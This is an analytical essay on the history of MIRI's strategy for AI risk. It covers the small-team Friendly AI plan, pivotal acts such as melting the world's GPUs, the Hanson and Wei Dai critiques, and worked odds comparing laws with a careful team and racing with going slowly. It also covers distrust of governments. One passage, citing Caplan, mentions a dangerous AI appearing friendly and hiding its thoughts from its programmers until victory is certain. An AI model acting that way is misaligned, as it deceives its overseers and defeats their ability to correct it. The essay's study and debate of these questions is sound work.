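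Yudkowsky also described a world in which no strategy works. In that world, one AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly AIs do, and no AI can stop people from building more. Sooner or later someone will build the AI that destroys humanity, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will turn up the ace of clubs. He thought the same objection ruled out AIs that their makers deliberately kept weak, unless those AIs could stop others from building strong ones. Whether one defector could destroy the world, he wrote, was a fact about the technology that people could not decide.

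This reasoning made him pessimistic about bans. One group can speed up a useful technology by itself, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and halting it usually takes everybody. He therefore preferred to ask which technologies to develop sooner. His classification seems too strict here, because a ban does not need everyone's consent if its supporters can enforce it on the rest. A coalition of powerful states might cut off a defector's supply of computer chips. Enforcement could fail, but such a ban would require a majority rather than unanimity, so it would be difficult but not impossible.

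He concluded, "The first AI must be Friendly." He admitted that he could not calculate the odds of a sharp jump in intelligence, though he thought one was likely. Because he might be wrong, he wanted a plan that would do no harm if the jump never came. In that case, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly, and the technical work would still be useful. He thought it safer to prepare for fast growth, because a plan designed for slow growth would fail disastrously if AI grew fast.

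This fallback may start too late. Yudkowsky himself said majoritarian strategies take decades, and people who wait to see whether a jump is coming may have only a few years left. Earlier technical work would help them know how to make AIs Friendly, but it would not give them a political movement. His argument shows that technical researchers should prepare for the harder case, but not that other people's early political work would have been wasted.

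A few programmers would also need some justification for settling everyone's future, and Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. The programmers would choose the method and, ideally, leave the results to humanity. Anyone who believed this could work had less reason to seek voters' permission, because the AI was supposed to follow their wishes more faithfully than an election would.

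### How much depends on the estimates

To compare relying on law with relying on a small team, suppose a hundred projects are trying to build superintelligence and catastrophe is certain unless some plan prevents it.

One plan is a law that makes 95 of the projects safe. Each of the other five has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The world survives only if all five are harmless, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A law that restrains almost everyone therefore still fails about two times in three, which is Yudkowsky's point about defectors.

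The other plan relies on a careful team that has a 10 per cent chance of being first to build an AI and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance of building one that protects everyone. The plan therefore has a 5 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.5) of saving the world.

The law may never pass, of course. If its chance of passing is *p*, it saves the world with probability 0.33*p*, which is more than 5 per cent whenever *p* is more than about 15 per cent. The team is the better bet only if the law is less likely to pass than that. Small changes to the other numbers move this break-even point a long way:

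| Change to the example | Law's chance of working if it passes | Team's chance of working | Law is the better bet if its chance of passing is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 5% | 15% |
| Each unrestrained project has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe | 3% | 5% | Never |
| The law misses one project instead of five | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| The team has a 1% chance of being first | 33% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

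Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is could still choose different plans if one thinks legislators have a 5 per cent chance of acting and the other thinks 30 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on his low opinion of governments as well as his views about technology. The chapter gives no figure for the odds of passing a law or for the odds that a careful team would finish first.

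The example also treats the two plans as alternatives, though different people could pursue them at the same time. If the law has a 15 per cent chance of passing and the plans succeed or fail independently, pursuing both gives nearly a 10 per cent chance of survival, about twice what either gives alone.

The risk also accumulates over time. If each unrestrained project has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe *every decade*, the 33 per cent chance of avoiding one under the law falls to 11 per cent after twenty years and to about 3.5 per cent after thirty. A law with gaps can only delay a catastrophe, and the delay is nearly worthless unless technical researchers can use it.

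### The conversation of October 2013

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had to defend the plan in October 2013 at a meeting with three sceptics. These were Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky opened by saying that the three sceptics often told each other MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

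Yudkowsky answered with his "just go do it", and the group argued about technical questions until lunch. Afterwards they discussed what might make him better suited to the problem than academics, and whether MIRI should try to involve academics. His view of politics depended on his view of AI. In an early remark, he said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation handling the problem if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters that people could plot on neat charts. But he expected the serious trouble to begin only after an AI had started to improve itself rapidly.

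Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. He wanted a large, decentralised field of brilliant academics, comparable to string theory. Muehlhauser said people often asked how a nonprofit team could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unfriendly one, and he called the objection quite reasonable. Yudkowsky said he did not really think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to direct resources towards it.

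But he did argue against Karnofsky's alternative. He could not imagine a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known, five years earlier, how to build an ordinary one. Muehlhauser added that research on Friendly AI might help other people build dangerous AI, so working in public could make things worse. Both points assume that nothing can stop people from building an AI once they know how.

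Karnofsky challenged that assumption. He said people had sometimes recognised that a technology was dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready, and that in many cases the government had taken control of it. He suggested looking for historical examples. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be shocked to learn tomorrow that the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, had a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's. He would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. He said he had no theory of why civilisation was neglecting it and was only reporting what he saw.

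Yudkowsky was less open-minded about whether anyone could persuade a government. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions, and Roosevelt paid attention. Yudkowsky thought this "totally wouldn't happen nowadays". Amodei answered that the geneticist George Church had recently won $100 million from President Obama, though he admitted it had taken more than one letter. Karnofsky said it was not that hard to get powerful people to support caution with a technology that had military implications. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this for AI, let alone productively. He could imagine famous AI researchers getting $100 million for AI to fight terrorists, but was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians.

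He then ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand only the dangers up to biotechnology, and that AI was "just beyond them". Amodei believed that DARPA, the American military research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. In his experience, its officials had been more worried than he thought justified.

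Karnofsky said he strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky's intuitions, and both sides were relying mostly on intuition. Amodei's examples show that officials sometimes listen to scientists, but none of the examples was about AI. No one in the transcript suggested approaching an official to find out whether officials would listen about AI, and the group went back to research problems.

Another of Yudkowsky's forecasts from that day is easier to check. Steinhardt expected AI developers to have good reasons to work on giving AIs the right goals. Yudkowsky asked who was doing so. Steinhardt could not name anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years. Within ten years, several leading AI companies had teams working on alignment. Yudkowsky could reply that most of them are not working on the hardest part of the problem. Still, he had underestimated how much people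 outside MIRI would respond, and the case for "just go do it" relied heavily on that estimate.

### Pivotal acts

MIRI's technical goal became more modest. Yudkowsky had first wanted an AI, later called a "sovereign", that would act for humanity on its own judgement. MIRI turned instead to a "task AI", which would do a limited job for its operators. People discussing the history in 2025 dated the change to between 2014 and 2016.

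A weaker AI may be easier to control, but other people can still build a stronger one. MIRI's answer was the pivotal act, in which whoever first had a powerful AI would use it to take a single action that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky had a different act in mind and kept it secret.

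In the comments on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a participant in MIRI's internal discussions recalled asking whether an AI might make billions of dollars instead. The others said no, because the act had to be much bigger than that "to fix the game board". They also considered using AI to develop nanotechnology or to copy human minds into computers. By this person's account, MIRI expected the leading AI to be so far ahead that even a deliberately limited and inefficient version could carry out the act. So the first-mover effect was still part of the plan.

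People dispute whether MIRI meant to perform such an act itself. Another commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a different plan. MIRI would make technical progress, build a large public research field and help the people who would make the important decisions to think more clearly. This commenter read the published articles on pivotal acts as advice to anyone who was going to build a very powerful AI anyway, and thought an international ban on AI would also be a pivotal act. If the term covers treaties, believing in pivotal acts doesn't require avoiding politics. At the time, however, people at MIRI seem to have thought that only a powerful AI could make a big enough difference.

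Andrew Critch, who had criticised the community's aversion to politics in 2021, objected to pivotal acts in 2022, specifically the idea that a team with a safe AI should forcibly shut down every other AI project. The objection applied even if the shutdown hurt nobody. Critch argued that other developers and governments would have good reason to see such a team as a threat, which would make cooperation harder and could lead them to race against it. The plan would also damage trust inside the team, since its members would be working with people prepared to force their will on the rest of the world.

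Critch also thought the argument for pivotal acts left out the possibility that a team with a powerful AI could first show the world what its AI can do, instead of having to stop everyone else itself. Governments that had seen the danger for themselves might then shut down the other projects by law, with far more legitimacy than a private company would have.

Critch's alternative depends on governments acting while the leading team is still ahead, so it looks much better if the lead lasts for years rather than weeks. The objections about trust do not depend on timing in the same way, because a team that announces a plan to disable its rivals' computers gives those rivals a reason to hurry however fast AI develops.

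### Hanson's case for many winners

Robin Hanson argued against the first-mover effect in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. He doubted that a small project nobody had noticed could, within weeks, become able to take over the world. He expected progress in AI to come from a great many separate advances, with no single team making most of them. He also expected a team that shared and bought improvements to overtake one that tried to invent everything itself.

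Hanson also read history differently. Humans did displace their nearest relatives almost completely, as Yudkowsky said. But the benefits of farming spread more widely among human groups, and those of industry more widely still, because people had become better at copying one another. Britain industrialised first without taking over the world's whole economy. Unlike chimpanzees competing with humans, AI companies can copy their rivals by reading their research papers and hiring away their engineers.

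Yudkowsky replied that it might be very hard for two AIs with different designs to exchange what they had learned, much as two people cannot swap pieces of their brains. He also thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would differ from any earlier invention, so past revolutions might be a poor guide to this one. A new farming method, for example, does not make farmers better at inventing farming methods, at least not quickly.

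Caplan's reply on Econlib shows how much the argument depends on speed. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI might appear friendly and hide its thoughts from its programmers until it was almost certain of victory, but he still sided with Hanson because he doubted that its gains would be rapid.

The evidence on copying favours Hanson's side of the debate. Lawfare published an argument that AI knowledge leaks out and that competitors rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer it. (To distil a model is to train another one on its outputs.) A developer that races ahead therefore often speeds up its rivals. That makes one project less likely to gain a decisive lead by steady work, but an AI that improved itself within days might still gain one before rivals could copy it.

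If Hanson is right, the small-team strategy loses its main advantage. Even if a careful team built a perfectly safe AI, there would still be many unsafe ones from other developers. People would then need common rules, which might come from legislators, courts or customers' buying decisions. These conditions are close to those under which Yudkowsky thought regulation could help, although Hanson does not argue for regulation here.

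### Wei Dai's case against racing to build a safe AI

Wei Dai accepted that AI might kill everyone but still thought MIRI's plan was a mistake. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argued that people could have recognised the mistake around 2013, before anyone knew how hard alignment would be. His arguments do not depend on Hanson's scepticism about rapid gains, so they apply even if a first-mover effect is real.

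He was most worried about dangers that a small team would fail to notice. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system is secure, and other experts with every incentive to find mistakes have checked them, yet somebody has broken the system years later because the proof rested on a false assumption. Friendly AI is harder and much less familiar than cryptography, and a small team working fast and in secret would have fewer people to check its work. Such a team could never be confident enough to switch its AI on, so it would either hold back, which would make the project pointless, or go ahead recklessly.

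Many of the possible mistakes were philosophical. To build an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection, designers need a view of what moral claims mean and of how a person's wishes change with knowledge, and philosophers disagree about both. Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky was too confident in his own answers, and that nobody should build controversial philosophy into a world-changing machine on a deadline. He considered it lucky that MIRI's ideas had fallen well short of working, because he thought that if they had almost worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

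The plan also raised a question of consent, because its success would at some point have given a small group the power to remake or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about the plan. Wei Dai compared this with the recent Statement on Superintelligence, which opposes building superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. On this view, politics is both a possible way to prevent a catastrophe and the way a project of this kind would get permission.

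He also blamed the plan for drawing others into the race. Shane Legg first heard about human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, an investor. Wei Dai believed that MIRI's example also encouraged OpenAI and made it harder for people who wanted to pause AI to get attention or money. The last point is hard to test, but slowing down was an unfashionable idea. As late as 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* asked why people did not consider it.

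Wei Dai himself had preferred to delay AI while making people more intelligent, for example by selecting embryos, and to leave the hard problems to the geniuses who would grow up as a result. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had considered enhancing human intelligence. He would have welcomed its success, but he feared it would take too long and that regulators would not approve the experiments.

One commenter, who had not been around at the time, defended MIRI. They thought Wei Dai had confused MIRI's attempt to build a Friendly AI with its efforts to tell people how important AI would be. The talk that influenced Legg and the introduction to Thiel were part of the second activity, which Wei Dai himself had recommended in 2004 in the form of warnings. DeepMind's founders probably did not see MIRI as a competitor, since the two organisations did very different kinds of research. This seems right,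 and it weakens the claim that MIRI's plan to build an AI started the race.

The same commenter said that any other project would have shared the remaining faults. An international laboratory run by governments would also have to rely on disputed philosophy, would miss some dangers and would give a few of its staff enormous power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first. The commenter thought MIRI's supporters had never called the plan good, only less bad than the alternatives. On breeding geniuses, the commenter said that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe.

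This defence is strong if somebody is bound to build superintelligence soon, but much weaker if governments can delay it for decades, because a plan that is better than certain doom may be far worse than waiting. The argument therefore depends on how likely political action is to work, as did the result of the invented example.

LessWrong users debated the question again in December 2025. One researcher argued that the world needs a race to build a Friendly AI, meaning a race against the clock in which researchers cooperate, not a contest between teams. The researcher also supported banning unfriendly AI and saw no conflict between the two, reasoning that even very successful regulation only buys time for technical research. An opponent replied that needing a Friendly AI does not make building one the best use of a group's resources, and accused MIRI of having kept its research closed and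 trusted nobody else. The opponent guessed that if MIRI had worked more on governance, public statements about the danger might have come a year or two earlier.

Governments can fall into the same reasoning as small teams. *Against Racing to AGI* rejects the view that a powerful country should hurry to build human-level AI before its rivals do. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, leaves less chance for safety research to succeed and may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect.

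### The premises in late 2026

The idea that a small independent team could build the first superintelligence now looks much less plausible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in December 2025, Scott Alexander guessed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 alone would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, which is 250 to 750 times the $100 million in Yudkowsky's comparison.

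AI developed in a way MIRI had not planned for. In a 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Neural networks improve a great deal with more data and computing power, which favours whoever can pay for them, whereas MIRI had hoped to win with better mathematics. The most capable systems so far have come from companies with enormous budgets. A good idea can still matter, and some people still think that superintelligence needs little computing power once somebody finds the right design.

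Yudkowsky was right that money is easier to get than global political change. Companies have raised far more than $100 million, and no global agreement restricts the development of superintelligence. But he did not foresee how the need for so much money would affect the people who raised it. A charity can ask donors for a few million dollars a year and promise only to be careful, but a company that needs tens of billions has to offer investors products and growth, which gives it a reason to move quickly.

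His belief in rapid growth has held up better. AI now does a growing share of the research that produces the next AI, so the process Good described in 1965 has begun, though people still direct much of it. Anyone who dismisses an intelligence explosion as science fiction has to explain why this process will stay slow. Caplan's expectation of gradual progress looks less likely to be right than it did in 2016.

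Even so, AI did not go from obscurity to superintelligence in a few weeks. The public has been using capable AI systems for several years, and officials have had time to see what these systems can do. Whatever happens next, this gradual period has already lasted long enough for political work. Yudkowsky had kept his fallback for roughly this situation.

Faster growth would not favor a small team either. AI that does research needs chips, so the developers with the most chips gain the most from it. If there is a first mover, it will probably be a very large company or a government. A few people at the top of it might still decide the outcome, and in that sense the strategy would be local, but they would not be a handful of mathematicians MIRI had gathered because they cared about safety.

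Small groups have found other work, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Astral Codex Ten estimated that two nonprofits that do this, METR and Apollo Research, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. They can discover that a model is dangerous, but the developer or a government has to act on what they find.

The high cost of training also makes a law more likely to work. When Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, it was reasonable to fear that any talented group with ordinary computers might cross the threshold, and no inspector could have found them all. A project that spends tens of billions of dollars needs huge data centres and specialised chips, which are difficult to hide. A law would have to restrain only a few such projects, so one passed now might miss fewer projects than an earlier law would have. This advantage will shrink if better methods let smaller groups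 build the same systems cheaply.

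## Distrust of government competence

Yudkowsky's preference for a small team depended partly on governments being unlikely to help. People at MIRI and on LessWrong also expected little of governments, but they often did not distinguish between four predictions. Officials might not understand the danger, might understand it but act too late, or might act in time but do the wrong thing. Governments might also each act sensibly on their own but fail to reach an agreement with one another. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because the problems differ. A good briefing could help an official who does not understand AI, but it would do little for two governments that understand it and do not trust each other.

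*Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013) collected opinions on how the world's leaders would handle AI. It cited a 2009 comment as evidence that Yudkowsky was pessimistic about them. Someone had asked what competitive or political system would make many squabbling AIs safer than a single well-designed one. Yudkowsky answered "None" and compared the question to asking how to walk faster than a jet plane. A reader pointed out that this remark was about AIs and implied nothing about how leaders would behave.

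### Four predictions about governments

In October 2013 Yudkowsky placed AI just beyond the dangers that governments could understand. He later gave a better argument, which does not assume that officials are unintelligent. In *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* (2017), a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, a character observes that venture capitalists often meet founders who are cleverer than themselves but have bad companies. Investors who believed every clever argument would soon lose their money, so they learn to distrust clever arguments. Voters learn the same lesson from politicians. An official who hears from hundreds of people with urgent causes is in a similar position, and may not be able to tell a true warning about AI from a false one.

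But officials do not have to judge the argument about AI risk themselves. In 2013 Muehlhauser made a case for optimism whose basic structure came from Carl Shulman. In it, leaders use simple signs of expertise, such as Nobel prizes, to find the best-informed people and ask them. This works only if the experts are worried. Few prominent AI researchers were warning of extinction in 2013, so officials who ignored the danger were not going against an expert consensus.

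Wei Dai made the best case that governments would act too late. He expected people to control weaker AIs with methods such as rewards and punishments, trade and law, which would fail on an AI much cleverer than humans. Because these methods would work at first, leaders would relax. They might try to slow AI down at the last minute, but probably too late to make a difference.

Paul Christiano expected something closer to the opposite. In the scenario that Muehlhauser quoted, people can see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead, and governments grow more concerned as it approaches. Each control problem is only slightly harder than the one before, and the consequences of failure are only slightly worse. Developers also have a commercial reason to solve these problems, since an AI that does not do what its owner wants is a poor product. Both men imagined gradual progress, but they disagreed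 about whether experience with weaker AIs would prepare people for stronger ones or mislead them.

Of the objections to government, the prediction that it would act badly was the closest to ordinary libertarianism and to Yudkowsky's rule of thumb that, nine times in ten, somebody botches a bright idea for government action. The philosopher Ken Taylor applied this prediction to technology. Nuclear weapons arrived during a war, when people were unlikely to use them well, and he thought superhuman AI would also arrive "in a context in which we make a mess out of everything".

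One of Muehlhauser's readers asked in reply which matters governments handle best, and how AI could become one of them. The reader's examples were weather forecasting, disease research and a statistical model that helped New York decide which buildings its fire inspectors should visit. The reader suggested that AI might belong in a boring department staffed by people with doctorates. Asking what governments handle best is better than asking whether they are competent, because a government that forecasts storms well may still regulate housing badly.

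The economist James Miller argued that even well-informed governments could fail to coordinate. In *Singularity Rising*, he imagined the American and Chinese militaries in a prisoner's dilemma, each deciding whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going slowly is safer for everyone, but each side has a reason to hurry whatever the other does, because the winner would control everything.

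An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the chance that AI destroys everyone is 10 per cent if both states go slowly, 30 per cent if one hurries and 50 per cent if both do. If nobody dies, states moving at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a state that hurries alone wins nine times in ten. Each state values its own victory at 1 and everyone's death at 0. The table gives the average value of each choice, first for a state that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as extinction, and then for one that thinks it is 80 per cent as good as its own.

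| Value of a rival's victory | Own choice | If the rival goes slowly | If the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go slowly | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0 | Hurry | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Go slowly | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | Hurry | 0.69 | 0.45 |

In the first case, each state does better by hurrying, although both would prefer that neither hurried. In the second case, each does better by going slowly, whatever its rival does. With these numbers, the better choice switches when a state values its rival's victory at about 47 per cent of its own.

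Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, made a similar point when she disagreed with Taylor. She argued that if Germany had built the atomic bomb and conquered the world, somebody would have benefited, but nobody benefits if AI kills everyone. Her objection is strong if leaders believe in the danger. If they think the risk is negligible, they again have reason to hurry, even if they could tolerate a rival's victory. Coordination therefore depends partly on whether leaders understand the risk.

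Miller thought companies had an even worse incentive. He compared investing in dangerous AI to betting on a racehorse when the world will end if the horse loses. The bettor can ignore that outcome, since money will be useless in it. Hanson replied briefly that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but gave no reasons. If Miller is right about companies, they need a government to restrain them, so his argument is an odd reason to avoid politics.

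Muehlhauser used a similar example from ice hockey in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the jobs people do.) When helmets were optional, players rarely wore them because a bare head gave a slight advantage, although almost all players would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. A league can impose such a rule on its players, and a government can impose one on its companies, but no authority can impose one on the governments of the United States and China.

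### MIRI's search for precedents

MIRI tried to find evidence in history. In 2013 it asked Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, to examine how policy-makers had dealt with comparable problems, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gives the initial findings. Sinick and Muehlhauser began by listing six features of the invention of AGI that a useful precedent should share:

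1. The threat may become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience of it by then.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
4. People may have to start preparing long beforehand, and do it thoroughly.
5. Policy-makers stand to lose a great deal themselves if they fail.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people everywhere.

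The clearest finding came from the 2008 financial crisis. Sinick relied on a book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who blamed the crisis on causes including inflated house prices, heavy borrowing, lax regulation and pay schemes that rewarded recklessness. Sinick noticed two failures that could recur with AI. First, Lawrence Summers and other powerful people had ignored Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, which suggested that such people are overconfident and neglect unlikely disasters. Second, some risks fell outside every agency's responsibilities, so officials could leave them to somebody else.

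The financial crisis hurt most businesses and workers, including many people in power, yet those in power failed to prevent it. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with AI. But financial crises were not new, preventing this one required national rather than global coordination, and some of the people involved received large bonuses.

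Sinick thought climate change was a poor precedent for AI. Its worst effects fall on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have much less at stake personally than they would with AI. He also judged the expected damage to be far smaller. In the median case, the poorest people would lose about 20 per cent of their income a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change saw virtually no chance that human activity would set off a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus.

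Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were a poor analogy for AI risk because the expected losses were too small. The highest estimate Sinick found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over fifty years, whereas the financial crisis had cost Americans about $13 trillion. A LessWrong reader had called Congress's failure to prepare for these storms worrying, but on this reasoning that failure is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a threat to everyone's life.

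The eradication of smallpox was a great success of international cooperation. The disease was still killing about two million people a year in 1966, and was gone by 1979. Countries that had already eliminated it had a selfish reason to help, since they were still paying for vaccination, which cost the United States about $100 million in 1968. MIRI thought the case only somewhat similar to AI, because people had known smallpox for millennia and several countries had shown that they could eliminate it.

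Sinick looked at the remaining cases only briefly. On cyberwarfare, experts disagreed so much that forming a view would have taken dozens of hours. For chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, Sinick summarised the first hundred pages of one book. Policy-makers might have solved a global problem with "surprising swiftness", though people disputed whether they had acted soon enough. Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 appeared to have made many poor decisions. Sinick argued that even a 1 per cent chance of all-out nuclear war counted against them, since they had every personal reason to avoid one. MIRI warned that this was only a guess.

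MIRI said it could not draw confident conclusions from so few cases. The study gives at most mild support to distrust of government. The main evidence against policy-makers came from one book about one crisis, while MIRI discounted one major success as too different and left another for later. Nuclear proliferation was still on its list of cases to investigate. Sinick was optimistic about how leaders would handle AI, and noted in *Elites and AI* that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used in war, although the world had more than ten thousand. Muehlhauser kept gathering material from audiobooks played at double speed, but said he was only collecting passages, not analysing them.

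### Would elites handle AI "just fine"?

Muehlhauser had also asked LessWrong's readers in 2013, "Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?" He used "elites" to mean the most powerful decision-makers in companies and governments. He argued for optimism in three steps. Visible signs would precede powerful AI, since progress in areas such as vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth. Leaders who saw these signs would take safety measures, as they had against asteroids. These measures would be enough, partly because early AIs could help make later ones safe.

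He did not accept this argument himself, for three reasons. He thought that leaders often failed to act despite plenty of warning, that their safety measures would probably be insufficient, and that there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI would arrive without visible signs. The last reason still allows that signs are much more likely than not, so most of his pessimism had to come from the first two, which concern the leaders' competence. One reader also doubted that selfishness would make leaders more careful with AI than with the climate, since whoever slows down bears the burden of doing so but shares the benefit with everyone.

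Muehlhauser gave his own view most fully in MIRI's 2014 essay. At a meeting of influential people, someone proposed that countries copy one another's best policies, such as presuming that people consent to donate their organs unless they opt out. Everyone agreed that this was obviously good but impossible, and moved on. Another time, he asked some economists how to get policy-makers to adopt solutions from a first-year economics course. They laughed and said it probably couldn't be done. He thought a civilisation that could not adopt such policies should not be playing with AI that improves itself.

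Since he gave this example, Wales and England have adopted opt-out systems for organ donation, Wales in 2015 and England in 2020. Governments can make such changes but may take many years, so the example now supports the prediction that they will act late rather than not at all.

The essay also opened with international relations professor David Victor's remark that limiting global warming to two degrees would take actions too heroic for this planet. A year earlier, MIRI had found in its own study that climate policy probably gave limited insight into how governments would handle AI.

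Muehlhauser admitted that the question was unsettled and would take at least a book to answer. He knew of no thorough case for either optimism or pessimism. He also conceded that someone in 1950 might have predicted a nuclear war within fifty years, yet humanity had avoided one, if only barely. But his pessimism led him to conclude that a civilisation ill suited to handling AI should start earlier and spend more, just as a short person who wants to play professional basketball has to practise more than a tall one. This is a good reason for more technical research and an equally good reason to start earlier on politics, if that is where the weakness lies.

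### The theory of *Inadequate Equilibria*

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asked when an outsider can reasonably claim to know better than the authorities, and sorted the causes of institutional failure into three groups. The people who make a decision may not benefit from it. They may be unable to get the information they need, even though someone else has it. Or people may be stuck in a bad equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing alone but everyone would gain by changing together.

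His main example was intravenous formula for babies who cannot digest food. From 1961 the fat in the standard American formula came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. Fish oil seemed much better. In one trial on babies whose livers were already damaged, 4 of the 42 who received fish oil died or needed a transplant, compared with 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply a correct formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. In 2016 doctors still needed a special permit to use Omegaven, the fish-oil product.

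Yudkowsky did not think anyone wanted this. Researchers who ran a large trial to confirm the finding would get little credit, because journals and universities reward new discoveries. Few people understood the chemistry, and those who did could not easily make themselves heard over everyone else demanding attention. *Moloch's Toolbox* explains why voters might not elect politicians who would reform the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. When the candidate with the most votes wins, a vote for a third candidate is usually wasted, so people vote for whichever of the two main candidates they dislike less, and good reformers have little reason to run.

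The theory explains how decent people can produce a terrible result, but it does not show how often governments do so. As a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue points out, Europe had already approved Omegaven. American officials were slow but not permanently stuck. After reviewing two single-centre studies, the FDA later approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children with this kind of liver disease. The agency added that nobody had established that Omegaven prevents the disease, so part of the scientific question was still open.

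Another of the book's examples has held up less well. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky said he had correctly judged that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. He saw no reason to assume that the bank's governors were acting wisely, because they would not earn a bonus if the economy grew. In 2013 the bank began creating far more money, and he reported that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3 per cent.

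In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013, apart from the recession that followed the financial crisis. It grew by about 2 per cent that year, with no clear change in the trend afterwards. Barnett did not think the Bank of Japan had been wrong to create more money. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the bank had never fully carried out the policy Yudkowsky wanted, but if so, the episode did not test his judgement.

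The Japanese case also shows that an election can lead a stuck institution to change. Shinzo Abe made monetary policy part of his campaign, won, and put so much pressure on the bank that it changed course. Yudkowsky himself called the example cherry-picked, and in *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, he warned against "false cynicism", such as concluding that parents must not really care about their babies.

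The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wrote that distrust of an institution is reasonable when its incentives are so bad that even insiders who know the critic is right would find it hard to act. AI in the 2010s did not obviously meet this condition. Few officials had heard the case for restricting superintelligence, so their inaction was not yet a sign that bad incentives were holding them back. The first cause of institutional failure in Yudkowsky's theory, that decision-makers have little personal stake in the outcome, also fits AI poorly, since officials who allowed a fatal mistake would die along with everyone else. The other two causes fit better, because officials may not know whom to believe and a country that slows down alone may lose a race.

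### What rationalists learned from COVID-19

The pandemic let rationalists watch governments respond to a global danger. In spring 2020 an AI safety researcher argued on a forum for alignment research that it resembled a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years. (Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles.) People expected a slow takeoff to be safer because governments could learn from earlier problems, notice warning signs and agree that the danger was serious. The researcher argued that governments had all these advantages in the pandemic and that most failed to use them.

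Governments had experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but did not apply its lessons to COVID-19, which spread before people had symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". One researcher concluded that, unless institutions improved, a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

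Wei Dai was even more pessimistic. He expected AI to become a partisan issue, and thought a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct a response. He thought reforming democratic institutions might help, but doubted any easy reforms were left because so many people had already tried.

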